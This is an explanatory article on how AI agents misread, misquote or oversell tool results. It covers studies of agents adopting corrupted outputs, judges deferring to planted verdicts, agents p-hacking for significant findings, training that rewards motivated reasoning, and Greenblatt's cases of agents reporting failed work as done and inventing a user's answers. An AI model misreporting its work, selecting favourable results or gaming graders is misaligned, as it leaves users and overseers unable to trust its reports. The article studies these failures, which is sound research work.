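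The agents' failure to warn users is harder to defend. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that contained adopted errors warned the user of a conflict, or 1.5% excluding Muse Glimmer. Yet some of the agents had questioned the result in their reasoning. In the code runs where Qwen3-235B adopted a wrong number, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and stated the correct value 64.2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the reasoning summaries from its search runs, but none of the corresponding answers mentioned it. The rates for the two GPT models were much lower, between 4.1% and 14.6%, but the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning, which may have omitted doubts the models had.

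The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models just after a code result arrived. The classifiers distinguished correct results from corrupted ones almost perfectly. This shows that the models' internal activity contained information about whether the result was correct, but not that the models used it when they wrote their answers.

The problem persisted in longer tasks. When a sub-agent's report on a long document contained a false claim, 94.7% of answers repeated it. In tasks that combined a lookup with a calculation, accuracy fell from about 98% when both results were correct to between 20% and 26% when both were wrong.

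Every tool result under study in these experiments was false, so the rates don't show how well agents would do by trusting ordinary tools. By the formula above, an agent with a very good calculator should defer to it nearly every time. But deferring is harder to justify when the result is off by a factor of 50, and instructing the models in the prompt to verify conflicting results only moderately reduced how often they adopted the false ones.

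### Agents that overrule their tools

Some models instead favor their own reasoning over the tool's output. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions from open-weight mathematics models that write and run Python code as part of their reasoning. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the result of its code, and in over half of the conflicts the model went with its reasoning.

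In one problem, a model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. It reasoned that the answer was 18, and its code returned the correct answer, 17, but it still answered 18. Xu and colleagues call this error "Tool Ignored". It accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and problem set they checked.

That figure is a share of wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often overruling the code was a mistake. The model had written the code itself, and Python will run a program even if it solves the wrong problem. A model that rejects the result of a program it wrote hastily may be right to do so.

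Xu and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of when the code deserved trust. A language model writes code one token (a short piece of text) at a time and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the highest of these probabilities at position *i*, their confidence score for a program of *n* tokens is

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

*C* is a geometric mean, so a few very uncertain tokens can lower it sharply. The researchers' software told the model to accept the output when *C* was above a threshold and to reconsider otherwise. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. The models' probabilities apparently contained useful information about the code that the models had not been using well.

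The two studies count different errors, so both results can be true. The overreliance study counted false results that agents accepted, while Xu and colleagues counted true results that models rejected. A model that is poor at telling good results from bad ones can make both errors. The studies also used different models. Xu and colleagues tested models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters that their developers had trained specifically on mathematical reasoning, so these models may stick to their own working more than a general-purpose agent would.

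### What the agent can recompute

Whether an agent corrects a tool depends heavily on whether it can do the work itself. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models school-level word problems and a calculator that had a 15% chance of returning a wrong value on each call. The errors were small, such as results that were off by one or had two digits swapped.

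Most models usually caught faulty tool outputs, often without saying so. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 without repeating the call or mentioning the error. Among the faults whose effect the researchers could trace, Claude Opus 4.8 made this kind of silent replacement in 57% of cases and Mistral Large 3 in 85%. These shares are approximate because the researchers identified the replacements with a keyword search that missed some and wrongly included other cases.

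They then gave five of the models chemistry questions that required looking up the energies of molecules. A model can't work out by reasoning alone that an energy of −46.2465 electronvolts is wrong. The agents used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 traceable cases and repeated the lookup in only 2 of 718. When the first retrieved value was wrong, 2% to 4% of final answers were correct.

Accepting a value that looks normal isn't a reasoning error, and few people would look up every number twice. A second lookup here would usually have returned the right value, since each call had its own 15% chance of a fault, but the agents had no particular reason to suspect the first result.

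The chemistry task also included the same faulty calculator. The table shows how often each model used a wrong calculator result, out of the cases the researchers could trace.

| Model | Arithmetic problems | Chemistry questions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 75% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 22% |

Three of these models had repeated between 41% and 70% of the faulty calculations on the arithmetic problems, but none of the five repeated any on the chemistry questions. Some of the difference may come from the size of the errors, because the calculator was usually off by one or two on whole numbers and by 5% on decimals. Adeniji and colleagues claim only that trust rises when the numbers are hard to recompute, and don't claim a particular amount.

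These results help explain the high adoption rates in the overreliance study, where gpt-oss-120b adopted 58.0% of the wrong code results. That study's problems included logarithms and powers to three decimal places, which are harder to check without running code. The researchers also corrupted every successful run, so rerunning the code could not give the right number. How readily a model accepts tool output seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the model.

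If the agent corrects a calculator's wrong result without saying so, the user gets the right answer but doesn't learn that the calculator is broken. The agent may not be able to recompute the next wrong result.

### A misquoted result in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that, in automated tests, the model sometimes misrepresented a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. It usually claimed that the tool had returned the more expected result. In one example Anthropic analysed, a tool returned 492 for a maths question whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

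The researchers first noticed that features associated with bugs and deception were active. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that tends to occur with a particular concept. To find out whether the model had meant to mislead, they traced which parts of the prompt had influenced the number it wrote.

The model computed 491 while reading the description of the program, before it called the tool. Its attention to that computation favoured 491, while its attention to the tool result favoured 492. The earlier computation had a stronger influence, and Anthropic concluded that this, not an intention to deceive, was why the model reported the wrong number.

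The features associated with deception became active after the model had written 491. Anthropic also trained a version of the model to describe internal activity in words, and it produced descriptions such as "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies like "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy once it had written the number.

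The model therefore first read the output according to what it expected, then came close to misreporting it by not going back to correct the sentence. The second half of this explanation is less certain than the first, because the detailed analysis covers one example and a language model generated the descriptions of internal activity. The model was right about the mathematics, but it wrongly attributed its own answer to the tool, which matters a lot if the user is trying to find out whether the tool works.

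Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes honesty in agentic work as "markedly improved" and the model as much less likely than its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported. It includes tests of whether the model uncritically reports flawed results, but no case study titled "Misrepresenting tool results". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's automated audit of that model tracked "disclaiming tool results" as a type of failure. A model that reports flawed code more reliably may also quote its tools more accurately, but better reporting of flawed code doesn't establish this.

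### Judges that already have a verdict in the prompt

An agent's expectation can also come from someone else. Developers often use a second agent to judge whether the first completed its task, and the judge's prompt may include an earlier reviewer's opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an opinion outweighs what the judge finds in its own investigation. Their judges could read the full record of the agent's work, run code, query databases and inspect files.

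Each judge first assessed every case three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence to the prompt telling the judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, this false note overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts. Even a remark from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten.

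In one case, an agent moved a 200-row database table. The judge confirmed that all the rows had arrived, with or without the note. It scored the work 0.99 without the note and 0.70 with it, and failed the run.

A panel of three language models compared the judge's investigation in each overturned case with its investigation of the same case without the note. The panel classified 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's harmful changes and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's as over-trust, meaning the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then reversed it to agree with the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or made up evidence.

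In most of their errors, the Claude judges read the evidence correctly but gave more weight to an expert's supposed opinion. Brown and colleagues call all the errors confirmation bias, but deference is a better word for these, and clearer evidence would not have helped much. The cases in which a judge stopped at the first sign that agreed with the note are closer to confirmation bias as Nickerson described it.

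For the two Claude judges, longer investigations were slightly more likely to end in a reversal, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23. Difficult cases probably take more steps and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more suggestible. For the two open-weight judges, the correlation was negative.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more likely to report an error when the note asserted that the error was present than when it told the judge to check for it. More confident wording also had a larger effect. On four of the five sets of tasks, the notes were more effective at making judges condemn good work than approve bad work.

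An expert's opinion is evidence, so a judge should not ignore it altogether. The note overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, but it also corrected 30% of its wrong ones. If *A* is the judge's accuracy without the note, following a note that always contradicts the judge improves accuracy only when

0.30(1 − *A*) > 0.18*A*, that is, when *A* < 0.625.

A judge that is right more than about five times in eight would do better without such notes. Only about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation, and in the rest the judge agreed with a note that happened to be right.

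### Search agents given a wrong answer

An agent that starts from a wrong guess can fail to find the evidence against that guess, find it but not open it, or open it and still give the wrong answer. Xiao and Yu (2026) separated these outcomes in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They generated small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so models could not answer from memory. An agent could make up to eight tool calls to search the collection and open documents before it had to answer.

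One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In some runs the user added a wrong guess, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the agent to check it. The table compares these runs with runs of the same questions without a guess. All figures are drops in percentage points. Counter-evidence means a document that supports the correct answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Runs in which a search returned counter-evidence | Runs in which the agent opened it |
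|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5. For the two GPT models, nearly all of the loss occurred during the search. Qwen3-Next usually still received the counter-evidence in its search results but opened it less often. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku opened it about as often as before but were still more likely to answer wrongly. MiniMax named the user's guess in 45% of the runs in which it had opened a document contradicting that guess.

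The GPT models' problem may be how they worded their queries rather than a preference for agreeable evidence. The search tool matched keywords, so a query that included "Maren Corvane" returned documents that mentioned Maren Corvane. An agent could include the name in good faith, since the user had asked it to check that name. The experiment also can't distinguish belief in the guess from a wish to please the user. When the agents stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, which suggests that the user's authority contributed to the effects.

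Reading more counter-evidence doesn't always make an agent more accurate. When MiniMax was told to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, the rate at which it opened counter-evidence rose by 7.0 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Given the same instruction, GLM-5 opened hardly any more counter-evidence, yet its accuracy rose by 30.1 points. The instruction seems to have changed how GLM-5 used the documents it was already reading.

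Earlier steps in a task can affect an agent much as an explicit guess does. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten search steps that had followed a false trail, and compared it with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87% of runs after the irrelevant searches, but in 23.5% after the false trail. Seven other models also switched less often after the false trail, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Describing the work as a previous assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference, so attachment to its own work does not explain why an agent persists.

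*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) shows the same persistence with a tool that stopped working. Qwen 3.6 27B had been using a function to search for files when the researchers changed what the function did, and its calls began to return empty lists. The model suggested that the file might have a different name, such as one with a number at the end, and called the function several more times in a row, each time with a new pattern. It did not take the empty lists as a sign that the function had changed. A series of empty results from searches that should have covered most of the possibilities is much stronger evidence of a broken tool than a single empty result, but the agent has to consider the results together to recognize this.

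### Choosing tests that could fail

Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's number game into a test for language models. Each model received three numbers. For up to 45 rounds, it then gave its guess at the rule, proposed another three numbers and was told whether they fit the rule. The researchers tested eleven configurations of models from 2024 and 2025, some of which reasoned at length before each answer.

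Every configuration proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that contradicted it. The ratio of contradicting to fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, compared with 1.79 for Wason's most successful participants. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. Those that tried more contradicting triples tended to succeed more often, and prompts that encouraged this raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

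Klayman and Ha's objection applies here too. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it but point out that most of their hidden rules were broad, which makes contradicting triples more useful. The ratio is also an incomplete measure of good testing. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. It chose less informative tests but was better at working out the rule from the answers.

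A coding agent faces the same choice when it checks its own work. Suppose it believes the shop's discount was wrong only for orders of more than ten items, and has changed the code for those orders. If it tests three large orders and all come out right, it has confirmed that the change works where it expected it to. Testing a small order with a discount code could show that the diagnosis was too narrow. If the agent never runs that test, it won't see any output that contradicts its diagnosis.

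## When agents favour the result that suits them

A passing test lets an agent end its task without more work, is likely to please the user, and may earn a reward during training. A reading is convenient for an agent if it leads to outcomes like these.

Agents can also favour a result that is bad news. The head of an AI security company gave an example in a comment on the April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. The company's agents scan software for security flaws. When they find none, they tend to report harmless features as problems, such as a web page that loads a script from Google Analytics. An agent whose task is to find flaws may treat finding none as a failure.

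### How people treat unwelcome results

The standard account of this bias in people is a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer.

According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach that conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. They don't notice that their preference influenced which memories and rules they searched for, or that they could have justified the opposite conclusion in the same way. If agents work similarly, conflicting tool output is especially risky because it gives an agent inclined to stop real evidence to cite, such as an exit code of 0.

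In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked people to test their own saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency, using a strip of ordinary paper that never changed colour. They told some participants beforehand that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before deciding the test was finished, and more of them repeated it.

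Emily Balcetis and David Dunning found in 2006 that wishes can also affect what people see. They briefly showed participants a figure that could be either the letter B or the number 13. One reading would get the participant a glass of orange juice and the other an unpleasant-smelling drink. Most participants reported the reading that would get them the juice. Some could have seen both and reported only the better one, so Balcetis and Dunning ran further experiments with indirect measures such as eye movements. These also suggested that the wish had affected perception.

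Results like these are hard to interpret because a welcome result is often also the expected one. Most people who feel well expect to be healthy, so a sign of illness both surprises and worries them. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted all the existing evidence for motivated reasoning as the effect of prior beliefs. The same problem arises with an agent that expects its fix to work.

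### Repeating a failed test but not a passed one

An agent would resemble Ditto and Lopez's participants if it reran a failed test but accepted a pass at once. This habit distorts the outcome even if the agent reads every run correctly. Suppose again that `test_discount` fails 20% of the time when the code is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong. Wrong code passes a single run 5% of the time, but if the agent reruns the test until it passes, up to five runs in total, wrong code will pass in 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of cases.

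Now suppose the agent starts out 80% confident in its fix, or odds of 4 to 1, and the test fails twice and then passes. A pass on the first run would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16 and raised its confidence to 98%. But the ratio for the whole sequence is

(0.20² × 0.80) / (0.95² × 0.05) ≈ 0.71,

which lowers its confidence to 74%. If the agent tells the user only about the last run, it presents weak evidence against the fix as strong evidence for it.

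Rerunning a failed test is often sensible, particularly if the failure was surprising. But it is a mistake to rerun tests only when the results are unwelcome, or to ignore the earlier results once a rerun gives a welcome one. An agent with good reason to doubt its fix should be just as ready to rerun a test that passes unexpectedly.

Researchers could look for this pattern in command logs by comparing how often an agent repeats a test after a failure and after a pass. Passes and failures would have to be equally reliable and equally expected. Some existing counts cover part of this. Adeniji and colleagues counted how often models repeated a faulty calculation, but a wrong sum was no less convenient for the model than a right one. The agents in *FeatureArc* mostly dismissed their failed tests without rechecking them, which takes even less work than a rerun. Neither count makes the full comparison,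 so the parallel with the test strips is still a hypothesis.

### How training can reward apparent success

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader (which may be a program, a person or another language model) scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores only the agent's final report, a convincing false claim of success gets the same score as a true one.

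A simple calculation shows when honesty pays. Suppose an agent knows that a test has failed. An honest report of the failure earns *r*, an accepted claim of success earns 1, and a false claim that the grader catches costs *k*. If the grader catches a share *d* of false claims, claiming success earns (1 − *d*) − *dk* on average. Honesty therefore earns more when

*r* > (1 − *d*) − *dk*, that is, when *d* > (1 − *r*)/(1 + *k*).

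With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, the grader has to catch more than 40% of false claims for honesty to be the better option. If an honest failure earns no reward and a false claim carries no penalty, catching every false claim only makes the two options equal.

An agent that sincerely misread the log gets the same score as one that lied about it, so training can reinforce favourable misreadings as well as lies. Training can also discourage checking, because a thorough test takes effort and can't raise the agent's score if the grader would never have found a fault.

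According to one comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, training rewards looking successful and being successful equally when a grader can't tell them apart, and looking successful is usually easier. Equal rewards don't favour either behaviour by themselves, but a model will probably come across the easier one more often in its attempts, and any penalty for long attempts would add to that advantage.

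The argument is weaker for tasks that a program can check, such as code that has to pass hidden tests. Even there, the score may depend only on the code and not on what the agent tells the user. This reasoning is based on incentives, not on measurements from any company's training.

### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested what happens to a model's reasoning when training has rewarded one answer and its instructions call for another. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, in five settings. In one, the model earned reward for complying with harmful requests. The other four used everyday choices, either between a safe option with a middling outcome and a risky one that could turn out better or worse, or between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Howe and Carroll trained a separate version of the model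 to prefer each of these four options.

For every training question, each model wrote 16 responses that included its reasoning. Howe and Carroll trained it to imitate the highest-scoring response and avoid the lowest-scoring one. They repeated this for ten rounds, by which time the models usually earned the maximum reward. They then gave each model new questions and a "constitution", a list of principles in the prompt that required the opposite of what it had learned. For example, the version trained to prefer safe options now had to favour risky ones.

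As training went on, the models followed these principles less often, and their reasoning increasingly twisted them to fit the trained answer. In one case, the model concluded that writing a racist essay would benefit society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. Both the version trained to prefer safety and the version trained to prefer risk showed this pattern, so general caution can't explain it.

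To measure the trend, Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within one point of the model's. But raters, whether people or models, may be quicker to call reasoning motivated when they see that it ends in a broken rule.

The prompt may have contributed too. In the four settings with everyday choices, Howe and Carroll prompted the models to state the answer they thought correct before working through the principles, which encourages the models to justify that answer afterwards. When they told the models only to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, but less smoothly.

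The reasoning also misled a model that was supposed to catch violations. Howe and Carroll asked the original Llama 3 8B whether each response followed the constitution, once with only the final answer and once with the reasoning included. As training progressed, seeing the reasoning led it to approve a growing number of responses that it correctly rejected on the answer alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake on at most 2 of about 60 responses. A developer who uses a small model to check an agent's work may therefore get better results by showing it the commands and their output without the agent's explanation.

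None of these tasks involved tool output. Training also made the rewarded answer the familiar one, so the experiment doesn't show whether motivation or expectation drove the model's reading. It does show that rewarding an answer can change how a model interprets written rules that contradict that answer. Howe and Carroll add that the model's written reasoning could faithfully record how it reached its answer and still mislead a monitor.

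### Choosing among statistical results

An agent analysing data can get a convenient result without misreading anything, by running several analyses and reporting the one that looks best. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. A result is usually called statistically significant if one at least as extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect, so an analysis chosen in advance would have produced a significant result about 5% of the time. The four frontier agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time.

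An agent doesn't need many attempts to reach such rates. If it runs *n* independent tests on data with no effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 54% for 15 tests and 88% for 41. Real analyses of the same data aren't independent, so an agent would usually need more of them.

To find out how strongly an agent's choice depends on the results, the researchers reset the agent and ran it again on many subsamples of the data. They then calculated a selection multiplier,

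λ = Pr(agent picks this analysis | its p-value is at least as favourable as the reported one) / Pr(agent picks this analysis).

λ is the factor by which a favourable result changes the chance that the agent picks an analysis, so a λ of 1 means the result makes no difference. By Bayes' rule, when there is no real effect, the probability that an analysis the agent picked has a p-value of *p* or lower is λ*p*, not *p*. With a λ of 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

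The agents varied a good deal, and one of them didn't select for favourable results at all.

| Data | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with no real effects | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reported a significant result 54% of the time |
| Simulated, with no real effects | GPT-6.1-Sol | Reported a significant result 88% of the time |
| A well-known minimum-wage study | GPT-6.1-Sol | Was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable |
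| The same minimum-wage study | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Chose the same analysis consistently |
| Immigration and support for welfare | GPT-6-Luna | Chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant |

GPT-6-Luna selected strongly for favourable results, even though it explicitly tried to limit its search. Some agents also adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had run. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, this didn't solve the problem, because the agents had already looked at the data when they decided which analyses to count.

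The prompts for the simulated and minimum-wage data asked for a compelling result, and a neutral request might lead to less selection. An agent can favour significant results by looking at the data before it settles on a question, so a high λ doesn't prove a motive. A coding agent could similarly try several test commands and report only the one that passed, without stating anything false.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

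An agent can be careful in choosing an analysis but careless in drawing a conclusion from it, or the reverse. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined both steps by having Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent made 20 independent attempts. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already tested this with the same data and reached widely varying conclusions.

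The next table shows the estimates under a neutral prompt. A significantly negative estimate supports the hypothesis. Each team or run counts equally in the percentages.

| Group | Estimates | Significantly negative | Not significant | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of the human teams | 342 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |
| Codex | 359 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |

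Most of Claude Code's estimates were not significant, and only 10% of its runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported. When the prompt told it to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, 90% of its runs reached that conclusion, even though the distribution of its estimates hardly changed.

The change was in how Claude Code got from the estimates to a verdict. A careful analyst uses a decision rule, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that, under the new prompt, Claude Code left out the rule instead of switching to a more lenient one. A run contained 53 estimates on average, and about a fifth were significantly negative, so in a typical run Claude Code could choose from around ten that seemed to support the hypothesis.

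In other runs, the prompt gave the agents the prior views of an anti-immigration researcher. This changed which methods they used, but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The contrast suggests that telling agents which result to find influenced them more than telling them what to believe. Few experiments on agents come this close to separating a goal from an expectation. But the comparison isn't exact, because the instruction to find support was also a more direct order.

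Claude Code reached these verdicts partly because it was following the prompt. They would mislead anyone who read the final report without knowing about the instruction. Checking the numbers would not reveal the problem, because the estimates were much the same as before. A reader would have to check whether the conclusion followed from all the estimates.

### Agents that seek to appear successful

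In the cases above, the prompt told the agents what kind of result to look for. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that agents also favour apparent success when nobody has asked them to. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to look as if one has done well, possibly at the expense of other goals. The argument is based mainly on Greenblatt's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

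In one example, an agent used an existing script to set up new machines. The script printed errors indicating that it had failed, but the agent reported the task as done without mentioning them. When Greenblatt later found that the machines weren't working properly and asked about it, the agent turned out to know that the script had failed. It had evidently read the output correctly but misreported it.

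In another case, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, so they didn't check the conversion. In its summary, the agent described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

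Greenblatt also suspects, with less confidence, that agents avoid checks that might expose a flaw in their work. They seemed reluctant to test whole programs from start to finish and preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass. Greenblatt guesses that failed tests coincided with low rewards during training, so the models learned to avoid seeing failures. Greenblatt acknowledges that poor skill at designing tests could produce the same behaviour.

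These are one person's observations, mostly from long, difficult tasks done with little supervision. Greenblatt expects the problem to be much less common in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, at least for tasks like those in the essay.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for similar behaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. A language model judged the transcripts and classed 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset as severe cases of overselling. Under its instructions, misreading a real log did not count as severe, but reporting a result with no source at all could.

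In one session, an agent had to interview the user and record the answers in a file that other agents would follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and it returned "User has answered your questions:" followed by nothing, sixteen times in a row. After each call, the agent's reasoning named a specific choice that the user had supposedly made, and the agent saved these choices as the user's decisions. The tool's wording could have misled the agent into thinking that the user had replied, but it didn't support any particular choice. Supplying the missing answers itself let the agent continue the task, and the user later asked where they had come from.

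### Habit, pursuit of reward or poor judgement

In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company accepted most of Greenblatt's observations but disputed how worrying they were. The commenter argued that the models follow simple heuristics learned in training rather than pursuing a strategy, don't persistently misrepresent their work, and generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt's essay takes a similar view, attributing the behaviour largely to a mixture of motivations that did well in training rather than to a single coherent aim.

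How to fix the problem depends on whether the agent is acting out of habit or pursuing reward. A habit continues even when it stops earning reward, but a better prompt or a required check may be enough to correct it. An agent that pursues reward will change its behaviour when the route to reward changes, so it might satisfy the check without doing the work.

Greenblatt's observations support both views. The agents kept stopping early even when the instructions clearly asked for thorough work, which suggests a habit. They also admitted failures as soon as someone asked, which is a poor way to protect a good impression. But when Greenblatt ruled out their excuses, they found new ones, including time limits that didn't exist. They also responded much more readily to a hint from a human user than to criticism from an AI reviewer. Another commenter argued that all of this fits a model that does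 whatever training would have rewarded. Researchers could test the two views by telling agents that an honest report of failure earns full marks. If the agents believed this and still claimed success as often, habit would be the better explanation.

A third possibility is that the agent can't judge its own work, so it may honestly report an incomplete job as complete. Greenblatt concedes that it is often unclear whether a failure comes from motivation or ability.

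The admissions seem to count against this explanation. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. In another case, an agent built a set of questions that accidentally gave away part of the answer. It displayed a sample without comment, but immediately pointed out the flaw when Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues. The agents apparently had the information they needed but didn't use it until someone asked. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, by contrast, people's biases shrank only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement. A late question may help an agent because it can reread the tool output, which is still in its prompt.

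But a question can also suggest its own answer. Greenblatt mentions that agents sometimes took a request to look for issues as a sign that there was one, and that one agent repeatedly asked where the problem was when there wasn't any. An agent that answers "no, I didn't finish" may just be agreeing with the suspicion behind the question. Researchers would need to ask the same question about finished and unfinished work. If the agent gives that answer equally often in both cases, the answer doesn't show that it knew the work was unfinished.

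An agent with poor sensitivity, which can't tell good work from bad, should err in both directions and sometimes undersell good work. But Greenblatt almost never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its own work. That suggests agents have a low criterion for declaring success, possibly combined with poor sensitivity. Training that rewards a confident tone could produce the same result even if the agent had nothing to gain from the claim.

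### Anthropic's guidance to Claude

Anthropic's constitution sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. When a long task runs into an obstacle, such as a failed test or a refused permission, Anthropic asks Claude to guard against motivated reasoning that would justify cheating or finishing a lesser version of the task. Claude may instead report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified.

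Under the guidance, an agent may end a task by honestly reporting that it failed, which removes one reason to prefer a convenient reading. Whether this works depends on what else the model has learned. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, written principles had less and less effect as training rewarded the opposite behaviour. That result doesn't carry over directly to Claude, because Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, while the models in the experiment saw the principles only in the prompt, after training.

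In Greenblatt's experience, Opus 4.5 often ignored a direct instruction to overcome its tendency to stop early. Giving it a checklist to complete before finishing helped somewhat, and requiring it to have a separate agent review the work helped more. Even then, the agent sometimes declared the checklist complete when it wasn't. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made performance worse overall because the agent spent too much time on unproductive steps.

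## Telling a parsing error from a motivated reading

An agent that merely finds a log hard to read should both miss failures and raise false alarms, whereas an agent that favours the result that lets it stop should miss failures but raise few false alarms. Signal detection theory quantifies this difference with two measures, sensitivity and criterion.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In this theory, each output gives the reader an overall impression of how strongly it points to a failure. The impression varies even among runs with the same true result, because logs differ and readers make random mistakes. Failed runs give stronger impressions on average, but some successful runs give stronger impressions than some failed ones. The reader therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and calls a run failed if the impression exceeds it.

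In the simplest version, the impressions from failed and passed runs follow two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, and *c* is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of failed runs that the reader calls failed, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of passed runs that it calls failed. The formulas for calculating *d′* and *c* from these rates are the same as for the agents in *AgentAbstain* that had to decide whether to stop. A positive *c* means that the reader needs strong evidence to call a run failed, so it leans towards "passed". The table shows three invented readers.

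| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, clear display | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Neutral, cluttered display | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Gains from a pass, clear display | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |

For the reader who gains from a pass, *z*(0.70) is 0.5244 and *z*(0.02) is −2.0537. Their difference gives a sensitivity of 2.58, and negative half their sum gives a criterion of 0.76. This reader distinguishes failed runs from passed ones as well as the neutral reader does, but needs more evidence before reporting a failure. The cluttered display lowers sensitivity but does not change the criterion.

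The cluttered display and the stake cause similar numbers of missed failures, 25 and 30 per 100, so false claims of success alone barely distinguish the two. False alarms distinguish them much better, at 25 per 100 passed runs with the cluttered display and 2 with the stake.

### Innocent reasons for a high criterion

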